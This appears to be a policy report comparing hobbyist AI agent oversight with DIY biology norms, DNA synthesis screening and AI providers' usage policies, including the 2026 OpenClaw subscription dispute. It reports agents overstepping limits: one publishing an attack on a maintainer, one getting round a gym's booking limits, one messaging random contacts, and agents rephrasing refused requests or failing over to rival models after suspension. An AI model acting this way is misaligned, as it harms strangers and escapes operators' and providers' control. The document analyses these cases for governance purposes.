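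Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* argues that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training in safety and ethics. In the 2021 survey, however, 76% of respondents held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Both could be true, because a physics degree, for example, includes no training in handling microbes.

In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), Sundaram argues that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much oversight the labs already have. She asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes people work more safely. Answering these questions would require comparing accident rates in regulated and unregulated labs, but amateur labs have no common system for reporting accidents.

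Guerrini, Spencer and Zettler (2019), in *DIY CRISPR*, combined a review of American law with interviews of 38 practitioners, supporters, critics and observers. They concluded that self-regulation seemed to be working "reasonably well thus far" in discouraging dangerous experiments on humans. They expected that risky experiments could increase as more people learned to use CRISPR, and recommended preparing both regulators and DIY groups for that. They found that existing laws might cover many amateur experiments, but that nobody had tested those laws in such a setting. Interviews can show what people in a movement disapprove of, but are weak evidence of what happens in private.

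### Self-injection and mail-order kits

On October 3, 2017, Josiah Zayner was giving a conference workshop on how to modify one's own genes when an audience member asked what was stopping him from following his own instructions. As a camera streamed the event online, he injected his forearm with CRISPR components he had designed to switch off a gene that limits muscle growth. Experts doubted that materials like his could edit a person's genes effectively, but a homemade injection can still cause an infection or an immune reaction.

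The usual checks did not apply to Zayner. He had a doctorate in biophysics and had worked at NASA, so he didn't need anyone to teach him. He didn't need a community lab for supplies because he owned The ODIN, which sells genetic engineering kits by mail. Disapproval had little effect on him, since much of his following came from his contempt for the system. Community norms work on people who want to look respectable, such as the Canadian amateurs Eireiner interviewed. They brought up Zayner unprompted to distinguish themselves from him, and one said that regulators "recognise we're not Josiah Zayner".

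Zayner said he received hundreds of emails within days from people who also wanted to inject themselves. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotech company, injected himself on stage with a homemade herpes treatment. (Eireiner attributes this injection to Zayner, apparently by mistake.) Zayner later said he regretted giving people the idea that such an injection was a stunt that could make them famous.

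The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in November 2017 by stating that any use of CRISPR in humans is gene therapy, which it regulates, and warning that selling kits for people to treat themselves is illegal. But *Regulating genetic biohacking* (Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the FDA had taken no public enforcement action over amateur gene editing. The reasons it gives include limited resources and the difficulty of detecting individuals. Sellers could also offer kits for editing bacteria, which is legal, and it was hard for the agency to discover what buyers did afterwards.

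Zettler and colleagues wanted the FDA to explain in plain language which experiments it regulates, publish guidance on common ones, and name staff whom amateurs could contact. They didn't think the agency needed new powers. They compared it unfavourably with the FBI, which had already built relationships with community labs.

In 2019, California passed a law requiring anyone who sells a gene therapy kit in the state to say on the website and on the package that the kit is not for self-administration. This warning may stop a buyer who hadn't realised the danger, but it won't stop one who has watched Zayner's video and wants to copy it, and it gives the seller a useful defence if that buyer gets hurt.

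Zayner and Traywick mainly put their own health at risk, just as people who give an agent free access to their own inbox mainly put themselves at risk. A plant project in 2013 affected other people more directly. Its team, which included two scientists with doctorates, raised almost $500,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and promised seeds for glowing plants to more than 6,000 backers. Grushkin and colleagues explain that the team could avoid regulation by inserting the genes with a gene gun, because the American rules covered a different method that used a bacterium. Both 2011 codes include respect for living things or the environment, but a team that thinks its plant is harmless can sincerely believe it is showing that respect. Kickstarter responded by banning later projects from offering genetically modified organisms as rewards. The team never produced the plant it had promised.

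In March 2017, authorities in Bavaria, Germany, tested CRISPR kits from The ODIN that should have contained only a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They found bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. No peer group had reported the problem. European health officials judged the risk to users to be low, but a hobbyist following the instructions perfectly would have been handling pathogens without knowing it, and a colleague at the next bench would have seen nothing unusual.

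### Did rules shrink the British scene?

The United States has no general ban on genetic engineering outside licensed labs. Germany bans it under its Genetic Engineering Act of 1990, and in 2017 a federal agency warned buyers of genetic engineering kits that they could face fines of up to €50,000 for using them at home. Britain requires anyone who genetically modifies organisms to register the premises with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, which in practice rules out doing the work at home.

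British DIY biology peaked around 2016 or 2017 and has since declined. In 2022 only two community labs in the country, in London and Cambridge, had the registration needed for genetic modification. Some commentators blame regulations that took effect in 2014. If they are right, even modest paperwork can drive people away from a hobby, and rules for AI agents could have the same effect.

The dates don't fit that explanation well. Britain already required registration under earlier regulations when London Biohackspace, probably the country's first community lab, opened in 2011. The scene then grew for five or six years under essentially the same requirement, including two or three under the 2014 regulations.

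The British organisers whom Eireiner interviewed mostly gave other reasons, including rising rents, too little funding, and a collapse in membership and volunteering during the pandemic. Some thought the craze had passed. One organiser said that no UK policy had been a barrier to their lab and praised the HSE's guidance as more detailed than anything they had found in the United States.

The same organiser also said that the barriers to starting out were "very, very, very high", because beginners couldn't experiment at home as some Americans do. An established lab could manage registration, but the requirement left beginners with nowhere else to experiment, so when a lab lost its lease, its members couldn't continue in their garages. The rules probably made the scene more fragile without being the main cause of its decline.

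A comparison with other countries supports this reading. The last column describes the situation that Eireiner found in 2020 to 2022.

| Country | Genetic engineering at home | Contact with regulators | State of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Fairly permissive, and home labs are common | Regular, with national meetings in 2016 and 2020 | Most labs survived the pandemic, but Montreal's closed and Toronto's group went dormant |
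| Britain | Ruled out by registration of premises | Occasional | Few labs left, with little contact between them |
| Germany | Illegal outside licensed facilities | Little or none | Growing, with much of the organising online |

Germany has the strictest rules of the three, yet its DIY biology scene held up better than Britain's. Most German community labs avoid genetic modification altogether, according to Eireiner (2025) in *Envisioning grassroots science*. Members grow mushrooms, build equipment or work on sustainable farming, and many agree with the limits. One said there was much more to do than "just engineering bacteria". The ban has therefore mostly changed what German amateurs work on rather than stopping them, although organisers complain that equipping a compliant lab costs too much.

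These findings come from 23 interviews, seven of them in Britain, with people Eireiner met mainly through events and referrals. Anyone who read the British rules in 2015 and gave up immediately wouldn't have been at those events, so the interviews may understate how many people the rules discouraged.

### Good norms or low capability?

Critics of self-regulation say the record is clean because most amateurs can't do anything very dangerous. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris describe how beginners struggle with even rudimentary experiments, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge learned by working beside someone experienced. DIY biologists say similar things. A Canadian member told Eireiner that there was "not too much to show" for the movement so far, and others argued that they needed no further regulation because their facilities were limited.

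If this is the whole explanation, the norms have never had a real test, and the record could change quickly as tools improve. CRISPR has already made gene editing easier, and AI models can now answer many questions that used to require an experienced colleague. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in 2026, lists DIY biology groups among the research spaces that may fall outside institutional oversight, and says their decentralised structure makes it hard to keep standards consistent.

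Defenders can reply that low capability is partly a choice. Nearly a fifth of respondents to the 2013 survey had doctorates and more than a quarter worked partly in professional labs, so some members could have attempted riskier experiments. Community labs chose to stay at biosafety level 1 and so did not host such work. CRISPR is also a partial test. Seven years after its arrival, Zettler and colleagues knew of no documented case of a biohacker experimenting on another person, though sick people and their relatives had asked for help. The known self-injections took place outside the community labs, whose policies restrict experiments on humans.

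This reply is persuasive about the labs but much weaker about people working alone. Even in the labs, it isn't clear that the movement's own norms produced the good record. Ikemoto (2017), in *DIY Bio*, argues that DIY biology tacitly took its values from institutional science and has no robust ethos of its own. She means this as a criticism, but it may help explain the record. Biologists had been arguing about the safety of genetic engineering since the 1970s, and amateurs who had trained at universities brought the resulting habits with them.

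DIY biology's record is good evidence that people can regulate themselves when they are trained, share a lab, and do difficult work with low-risk organisms. It is much weaker evidence of what a code of ethics achieves without those conditions.

### Would the same approach work for agents?

Hobbyists who run AI agents have little need for a shared workspace. Community biology labs have authority over their members because they control equipment and supplies that are hard to get alone. British members told Eireiner that their labs could obtain materials they normally couldn't order to a home address, so suppliers' rules strengthened the labs' authority. An OpenClaw operator needs only a computer and a model that may cost four cents a day. A club could offer a sandboxed network with imitation websites and volunteers to write to, so that agents could misbehave without bothering strangers. Such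 a network would be worth building, but hobbyists wouldn't have to use it, because the real internet is free and more interesting.

Without shared premises, operators also have no colleague nearby to see their work. Other people usually see only what an agent publishes, as matplotlib's maintainers did with MJ Rathbun. But OpenClaw's transcripts can be read later, which is an advantage over biology, where bench work can't be replayed. Operators could let a friend read a week of transcripts before giving an agent access to new accounts, and the friend would learn more than most lab directors know about their members. Few people will do this unless a framework or platform prompts them to, and transcripts containing private messages would need editing first.

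The difficulty of biology protects other people by limiting what beginners can do and by keeping beginners near experienced people while they learn. Ikemoto cites three German journalists who needed €3,500 and months of trial and error to make a home test that identifies the fish in sushi. By the time hobbyists like these can do anything risky, they have probably met someone who cares about safety. With AI agents, the model supplies the skill, so an operator can have a capable agent on the first evening without having met anyone or absorbed any norms. Chris Boyd set up his agent while snowed in, and it was soon sending messages to random contacts.

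Harm from agents also spreads faster than harm from DIY biology, though its worst case is usually milder. A dangerous organism can reproduce and no one can recall it, which is why Germany was willing to ban home genetic engineering before anything had gone wrong, although the ordinary bacteria in a community lab pose little threat outside it. An agent can send 500 messages before its operator can stop it, but someone can, at least in principle, delete a post or apologise for a message. Zayner's imitators had to obtain materials and inject themselves, whereas a hobbyist can copy another agent's skills and personality file in seconds, including any faults, and strangers will bear much of the risk. A biology group therefore has time to discuss a bad idea before many people try it, while agent operators may hear the objections only after thousands of copies are running.

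Because of these differences, a code of ethics would achieve less for agents than it did for biology, where it already depended heavily on labs and suppliers. The advice service would transfer much better. Andrew, whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, had learned beforehand that the agent could get round the gym's limits. Rathbun's operator knew that people were angry about the article on Scott Shambaugh. Either of them would have benefited from being able to ask a knowledgeable person "my agent has done this, should I switch it off?" without having their name published. OpenClaw's process for reporting security flaws doesn't cover such questions.

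Such a service would reach only operators who notice a problem and care about it. It would also need steady funding and people who reply. Ask a Biosafety Expert had foundation money and professional volunteers, but still closed after several years. Some community labs looked active but had stopped responding, and some members call these "zombie spaces". Eireiner found dozens of unanswered messages from newcomers on their pages. In Germany, one amateur who wanted to talk to a regulator ended up asking Eireiner whom to contact.

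## Screening customers who order synthetic DNA

Someone who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company that makes it to specification. Many of these companies examine both the order and the customer first, so they, like the people who run community labs, check on amateur biologists. This practice, called gene synthesis screening, is probably the closest precedent for asking AI companies to control what hobbyists do with their models. In both cases a supplier has to decide whether to sell something powerful to a stranger who is almost certainly harmless.

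### What a supplier checks

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* divides screening into two checks. In sequence screening, software compares the order with databases of DNA from dangerous organisms and toxins, and flags a match as a "sequence of concern". In customer screening, the company finds out who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate scientific use for the order. It verifies the customer's identity when they open an account, and looks at the shipping and payment details of each order. It inquires further into what the customer wants the DNA for only if the order is flagged.

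A match with a dangerous virus does not by itself show that a customer intends harm, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pieces of such viruses. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) recommends leaving a flagged order pending until the supplier has reviewed evidence of a legitimate use.

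*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 10 pence per order for checking the sequence and 95 pence for checking the customer. For flagged orders, these rise to 53 pence and £73, because somebody has to search publications and company records. Many of the suppliers and others who commented on the American guidance named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

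Sequence screening can be free. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, an automated service that compares orders with an up-to-date list of hazards while keeping the customer's sequences private. Its developers tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. A supplier that wants to save money will therefore be most tempted to skimp on checking the customer, the check that affects hobbyists most.

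### Twenty years of mostly voluntary rules

In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count this among the episodes that led large suppliers to organise. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol, partly to prevent "venue shopping", in which a buyer tries different companies until one sells. They also expected the government to act, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the industry's early efforts were partly meant to make any official requirements well-reasoned.

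HHS published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. It could do little more, because the US government has no authority to regulate the sale of most synthetic DNA, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. But the government can attach conditions to its own funding, and a White House framework of April 2024 did so for federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Recipients could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, and suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

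On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline. Suppliers that want federally funded customers must now screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a system that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

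CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* calls NIST's verification the main change from the old framework. HHS will publish a list of qualifying suppliers. Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

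Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification as real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. 王 (2026) reports his comments in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the journal *Science*'s coverage.

A larger weakness is that the policy doesn't cover individuals, companies or private labs that take no federal money. It describes screening of all orders as a hoped-for goal but includes no way to enforce it. The American rules are therefore strictest for researchers who already have a biosafety officer, and they don't cover hobbyists working at home.

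Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap if their sponsors agree on a combined version. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter asking for screening to be required by law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it in June, alongside leaders of companies that make DNA. The AI executives have therefore endorsed mandatory screening of another industry's customers.

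Other countries have done less so far:

| Place | Rule | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences money and the suppliers that sell to them | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
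| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal would be the strongest, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. As late as July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers.

### How many risky orders get through

There is little public evidence on how well suppliers screen customers. In the best-known test, in 2023, researchers at MIT tried to buy a dangerous virus's genetic material from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. This suggests that a skilled buyer who meant harm could have gotten past almost all suppliers' checks at the time. It doesn't mean that suppliers miss 95% of ordinary risky orders, because the researchers were deliberately trying to evade the checks.

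Screening software also needs continual updates. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that widely used screening programs often missed them. Most of the developers then updated their programs, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers tested the software under good conditions, however, and a supplier can still lose the benefit by running an old version or approving a flagged order without proper review.

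*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. That these are goals for 2030 suggests the industry has not met them yet. Under the new American policy, NIST will run tests of this kind on both screening systems and suppliers, so better figures may become available.

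### Buyers without an institution

A supplier cannot check a hobbyist's DNA order with an employer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares the American framework of 2024 with the British guidance, the IGSC protocol and an international standard. All four call for checking a customer's institution before selling a sequence of concern. The American and British texts at least partly allow for customers without institutional oversight, who face stricter checks.

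Official US guidance is fairly generous about the evidence customers can provide. HHS lists a dozen kinds and asks suppliers to review one or more of them. The list includes an institutional affiliation and a biosafety officer's name, but also a research plan, a business licence, a grant number and a publication record. ASPR, which is part of HHS, adds "if applicable" after affiliation.

HHS also gives a hypothetical example. A DIY biology enthusiast with no affiliation orders DNA to her home for a data storage experiment, and the supplier finds that part of the order matches a plant virus, which she hadn't known. The supplier offers to ship everything except that part unless she can explain more. She sends her research plan, several peer-reviewed articles about her work and a newspaper clipping about her appearance at iGEM, the student competition, and the supplier fills the whole order.

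The case is encouraging because the supplier asks a question before refusing and offers the customer most of the order either way. But few hobbyists have several peer-reviewed articles. An amateur with only a research plan might or might not satisfy the same guidance, since each supplier decides how much evidence is enough.

Evidence about which suppliers refuse individuals is mostly anecdotal. In *Where do DIY Biologists get things like Crispr or genes* (2017), a discussion among amateurs, one member wrote that only some DNA suppliers required institutional backing. Another said that most companies would ship to a business address but not to a home. The discussion is nine years old, but British amateurs later gave Eireiner a similar account, saying they needed their community lab's address to obtain materials. Carter and colleagues suggest that a request for home delivery, like an attempt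 to stay anonymous, could prompt further checks everywhere. Further checks are better than a flat refusal because an address reveals very little about the buyer's intentions.

Community labs can, in principle, vouch for their members. Carter and colleagues describe forms from IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that supports screening. When an order is flagged, a biosafety officer or another professional responsible for the project's risks can sign the form. An early draft required this signature from every established institution, but IBBIS dropped that requirement after learning that some highly reputable research labs have no formal approval process.

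An institution that can't provide the signature may now instead show at least two of the following: it is an established legal entity, it provides safety training or oversight, it has a life sciences mission, or a regulator has approved its work. A registered community lab that trains its members could show at least two of these, and Carter and colleagues explicitly count community laboratories among legitimate institutions. Someone working alone at home would find it much harder to qualify.

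Automation could make checks cheaper without making them fairer to amateurs. Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models 41 customer profiles to investigate. The best model decided correctly whether to flag a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. Using it reduced the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, which includes the cost of a human making the final decision. All the customers were researchers found through publications, patents or news reports. Screeners also had to raise a flag when they couldn't find the information they needed. An honest beginner with no public record would tend to be flagged under that rule.

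If AI providers asked the same questions, most hobbyists could prove who they are but would struggle to prove they have a legitimate use for an agent. Someone who wants help with email has no equivalent of a biosafety officer to vouch for them. An operator might show a history of open-source work or a reference from a club, but the provider would have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

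Asking about purpose might not catch the right people either. Andrew, whose agent cancelled the stranger's gym booking, worked in AI and wanted to book exercise classes. MJ Rathbun's operator could have truthfully described a project to fix bugs in scientific software. A sensible reviewer would have approved both. In Rathbun's case, a verified name on file would have been more useful than a stated purpose, because Shambaugh's complaint could then have been directed to an identifiable person.

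### Suppliers that don't screen, and machines that make DNA on site

Suppliers that screen orders can lose business to those that don't. NTI notes that the new policy's preamble mentions responsible firms having to compete with firms that skip safeguards. According to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, this competitive pressure grows as DNA gets cheaper, because screening then makes up a larger share of the price. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

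Someone who orders a dangerous sequence by mistake will probably use a well-known supplier and benefit from its checks, even if a competitor has none. Gaps in screening matter more when buyers intend harm, because they need only one company that will sell. Monrad and colleagues therefore want suppliers and governments to preserve some "strategic ambiguity", so that these buyers can't easily tell which companies are lax. If the researchers' coverage target is only just met, nearly one company in five will still not screen fully.

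AI providers would find that ambiguity hard to maintain. An OpenClaw operator can find out whether a model will do something by asking it, and can easily switch providers if it refuses. A DNA buyer looking for a lax supplier has to approach each company with an order that might lead to a report to the FBI. Lax AI providers therefore probably undermine careful ones more than lax DNA suppliers do, at least for operators who are trying to get round the rules. Most hobbyists aren't, and for them the checks at the popular providers would still do some good.

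Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases. They estimate that a US screening requirement could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply in order to sell there. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have already joined the IGSC, although China has no national screening policy.

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, without an outside supplier. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* predicts that they will speed up research considerably, because labs won't have to wait for deliveries. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that they also bypass centralised screening. The new American policy addresses this by requiring that machines bought by federally funded labs reject any job a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with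 limited exceptions for offline use.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that this leaves out the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it, 王 reports. Gronvall also pointed out that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

A DNA synthesiser is easier to control than an AI model running on someone's own computer. The manufacturer can build an authorisation step into each new machine and, in some cases, check the customer again when they reorder the special chemicals it uses. A downloaded model needs no provider or chemicals, and anyone can copy it for free.

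### A DNA order and an agent's requests

Screening works as well as it does partly because DNA orders are convenient to inspect. The supplier has the complete sequence before it makes anything, any dangerous part of that sequence looks the same whoever orders it, and a delay of a few days rarely ruins an experiment.

An agent's requests have few of these advantages. Even if an agent on OpenClaw's half-hourly schedule sent only one request each time it ran, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of requests would raise a false alarm about every two days. Reviewing those alarms would cost about $6.70 a day at Acelas and colleagues' figure of $14.04 per manual check, far more than a cheap agent costs to run. Checking a customer costs much less because it happens only once, when they open an account. After that, software would have to handle nearly all the screening, and people would review only the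 most serious cases.

Providers also have no list of dangerous requests comparable to a list of dangerous sequences, except for a few subjects. A request for help making a pathogen or breaking into a bank is fairly recognisable from its content, so the comparison with DNA screening works well there. But most of the trouble hobbyist agents have caused so far came from ordinary-looking steps, such as cancelling a reservation or writing a critical article, which checking against a list would miss.

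The problem of scattered information is milder for DNA suppliers, but none of them automatically sees what a customer has bought elsewhere. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection for companies that share information about security concerns. Similar sharing might have helped with Rathbun, whose operator spread the agent's work over several model providers, but it would be much more intrusive than sharing among DNA suppliers. SecureDNA can compare an order with its hazard list without exposing the customer's sequences, whereas a model provider has to process the agent's text to respond, and that text may include months of private email from people who never agreed to this.

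AI providers do have one large advantage over DNA suppliers because they can intervene after a customer has started. A DNA supplier has no control over an order once it ships, so it must rely almost entirely on the check beforehand. An agent needs a new response from a model at every step, and the provider can stop responding at any time. Rathbun kept submitting code for six days after its attack on Shambaugh, and each submission needed another response from some company's model. A provider can therefore let most hobbyists start with light checks, provided it acts quickly on complaints and on patterns that appear over several days.

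That requires a complaint to reach the right company. An AI provider could keep customers' names for as long as DNA suppliers must keep their records, but that alone wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, who didn't know which provider to ask.

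## The terms of service of AI companies and the OpenClaw cut-off

When a model provider receives a complaint about an agent, it checks the agent's actions against the company's usage policy, the part of the terms of service that lists what customers may not do with its models. Every hobbyist who pays for a model has agreed to such a policy, and most have no other set of rules to follow. In early 2026, Anthropic and Google restricted people who ran OpenClaw. Their reasons had little to do with harm to strangers, but the episode is the best evidence so far of how quickly and how carefully providers use their power over hobbyists.

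### What the policies require of agents

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* deals with agents most directly, requiring users to make sure that the agents they build or run comply with it, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no separate rule for agents but prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) predates OpenClaw by eleven months and doesn't mention agents.

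| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A qualified person must review advice and decisions about individuals in fields such as law, medicine, credit and housing | A human must review high-stakes actions in similar fields | A human must supervise automated decisions that seriously affect people's rights in similar fields |
| Disclosure | Consumer-facing agents must tell outside users that they are AI | No deceit or impersonation | No pretending that a human alone made the content |
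| Other people's computers | No access without the owner's authorization | No breach of another's system | No malware or disruption of others' services |
| Treatment of people | No bullying or harassment | No harassment or defamation | No harassment, bullying or insults |

None of the three companies forbids agents from running code. An agent may run commands continuously on its operator's machine, as long as the code doesn't attack other people's machines.

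OpenAI gives stricter guidance for the agent it hosts itself. Its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells users not to automate stock trading and bars "concealing the role of AI technology". Someone who runs OpenClaw on an OpenAI model through the API has to follow only the general policy.

OpenAI once required API developers to submit their applications for review, according to the changelog under its current policy, and in 2021 it made clear that it didn't allow tweet generators. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November, the month it released ChatGPT, it dropped registration altogether and relied on monitoring instead. So for a time a provider supplied the advance review that hobbyists otherwise lack. OpenAI gave it up just as reviewing each customer's project was about to become a much larger job.

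### What a harmless experimenter may do

The three policies allow someone whose agent sorts email, fixes bugs or posts on a forum openly as a bot to run it day and night without watching it. Outside the sensitive fields, they don't require an operator to approve actions, read logs, publish a contact address or stop the agent after a complaint. They limit what the agent may do to others and leave the operator to work out how to keep it within those limits. MJ Rathbun's set-up would probably have complied with all three policies until the agent published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, which would have broken them all.

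These rules do little for someone harmed by another person's agent. A usage policy is a contract between a company and its customer, so a victim normally can't enforce it. Anthropic's disclosure rule requires an agent to identify itself as AI but lets it leave out "Anthropic, Claude, or the model used", which is the information Shambaugh needed. The companies also hold the customer responsible for harm. OpenAI's business terms, for example, make customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", but this is little help to a victim who can't find the customer.

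People who mean no harm can also break the rules. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, so a hobbyist who tempts their own agent to misbehave, to see what it will do, might be in breach. Anthropic prohibits getting round the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". That would cover Andrew's agent when it booked classes beyond the gym's limit. Because many websites forbid bots altogether, it might also cover an agent that looks up cinema times. The companies presumably ignore nearly all such breaches, so a harmless hobbyist relies more on their tolerance than on the wording of the policy.

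### How a provider enforces its rules

Developers enforce their policies first by training their models to refuse some requests. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models that score text for signs of prohibited use, can also block a reply as the main model produces it. Anthropic notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has violated its policy. Other software scans an account's activity for patterns, and staff can review the accounts it flags.

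For violations, Anthropic may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. ConductAtlas notes that the previous version didn't mention warnings. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated detection with human review and notifies people of confirmed violations. Repeated violations can lead Google to restrict someone's use of its AI products or of their whole Google account. An operator whose agent manages a Gmail inbox could therefore lose access to the inbox as well as the model.

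Most of these measures work best on a person at a keyboard. A person will usually read a refusal, but an agent's framework receives it as more text, and the agent may try again in different words. A warning email may arrive in an inbox that the agent sorts. Even a suspension doesn't switch the agent off. OpenClaw's setup page for Claude models, *Anthropic*, links to instructions on failover, which moves the agent to another model when the first is unavailable. An agent suspended at night by one company could be running on a rival's model before its operator woke up.

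### Anthropic's blocks, and the changes of course that followed

On January 9, 2026, Anthropic began to block outside tools that ran on its flat-rate subscriptions. VentureBeat explains that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, reused the login tokens that Anthropic issues to subscribers and labelled its requests as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Subscribers could run OpenCode around the clock without paying usage-based rates. Garry's List (2026), a critic's account, reports that Anthropic gave no warning and that tools broke overnight.

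Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the outside tools made faults hard to diagnose because they created unusual traffic without telemetry, the automatic reports that official software sends to its maker. Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some customers by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that by the next day the company had lifted all the bans it knew of. By then OpenCode had released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions.

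In February Anthropic put the restriction in writing. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that the new documentation prohibited using a subscription login "in any other product, tool, or service", and that after an outcry the company said nothing was changing. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, OpenAI extended its own subscriptions to OpenCode and two similar tools at about the same time.

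Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on X late on Friday, April 3, that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw. The change took effect the next day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Operators could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid for each token. Subscribers got a credit worth one month's fee, discounts on prepaid usage and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), a full refund if they asked for one. OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change Anthropic's mind. By Steinberger's account, they delayed the change by a week.

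Most of this didn't last. By April 22, King of Computer Media's *According to OpenClaw's official documentation* (2026) was reporting that OpenClaw users could again use a Claude subscription through Anthropic's command-line tool. In May, Anthropic announced that outside agents would draw on a separate monthly credit (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)). Anthropic suspended that plan in June, two hours after announcing that it was in effect, according to iFeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026).

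In its most recent statement, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic says that third-party apps count against ordinary subscription limits "for now". But in July Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a notice in another coding agent that warned subscribers of per-token charges outside their plan. On its legal page for Claude Code, Anthropic says subscription logins are meant for "ordinary use" of its own applications and reserves the right to enforce this without notice. A hobbyist who read all three pages still could not be sure whether a subscription covered an OpenClaw agent.

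### Why a flat fee and a constantly running agent don't fit

A flat fee works when light users offset heavy ones. Axios estimates that a person sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests. Subscriptions have usage limits, but Anthropic's advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage". Presumably most subscribers stay well below them, while an agent can reach them every day.

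In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst and self-described demanding user reports that an assistant formerly covered by a Claude Max subscription would have cost $25 to $50 a day after the change, or $750 to $1,500 a month. The subscription cost at most $200 a month.

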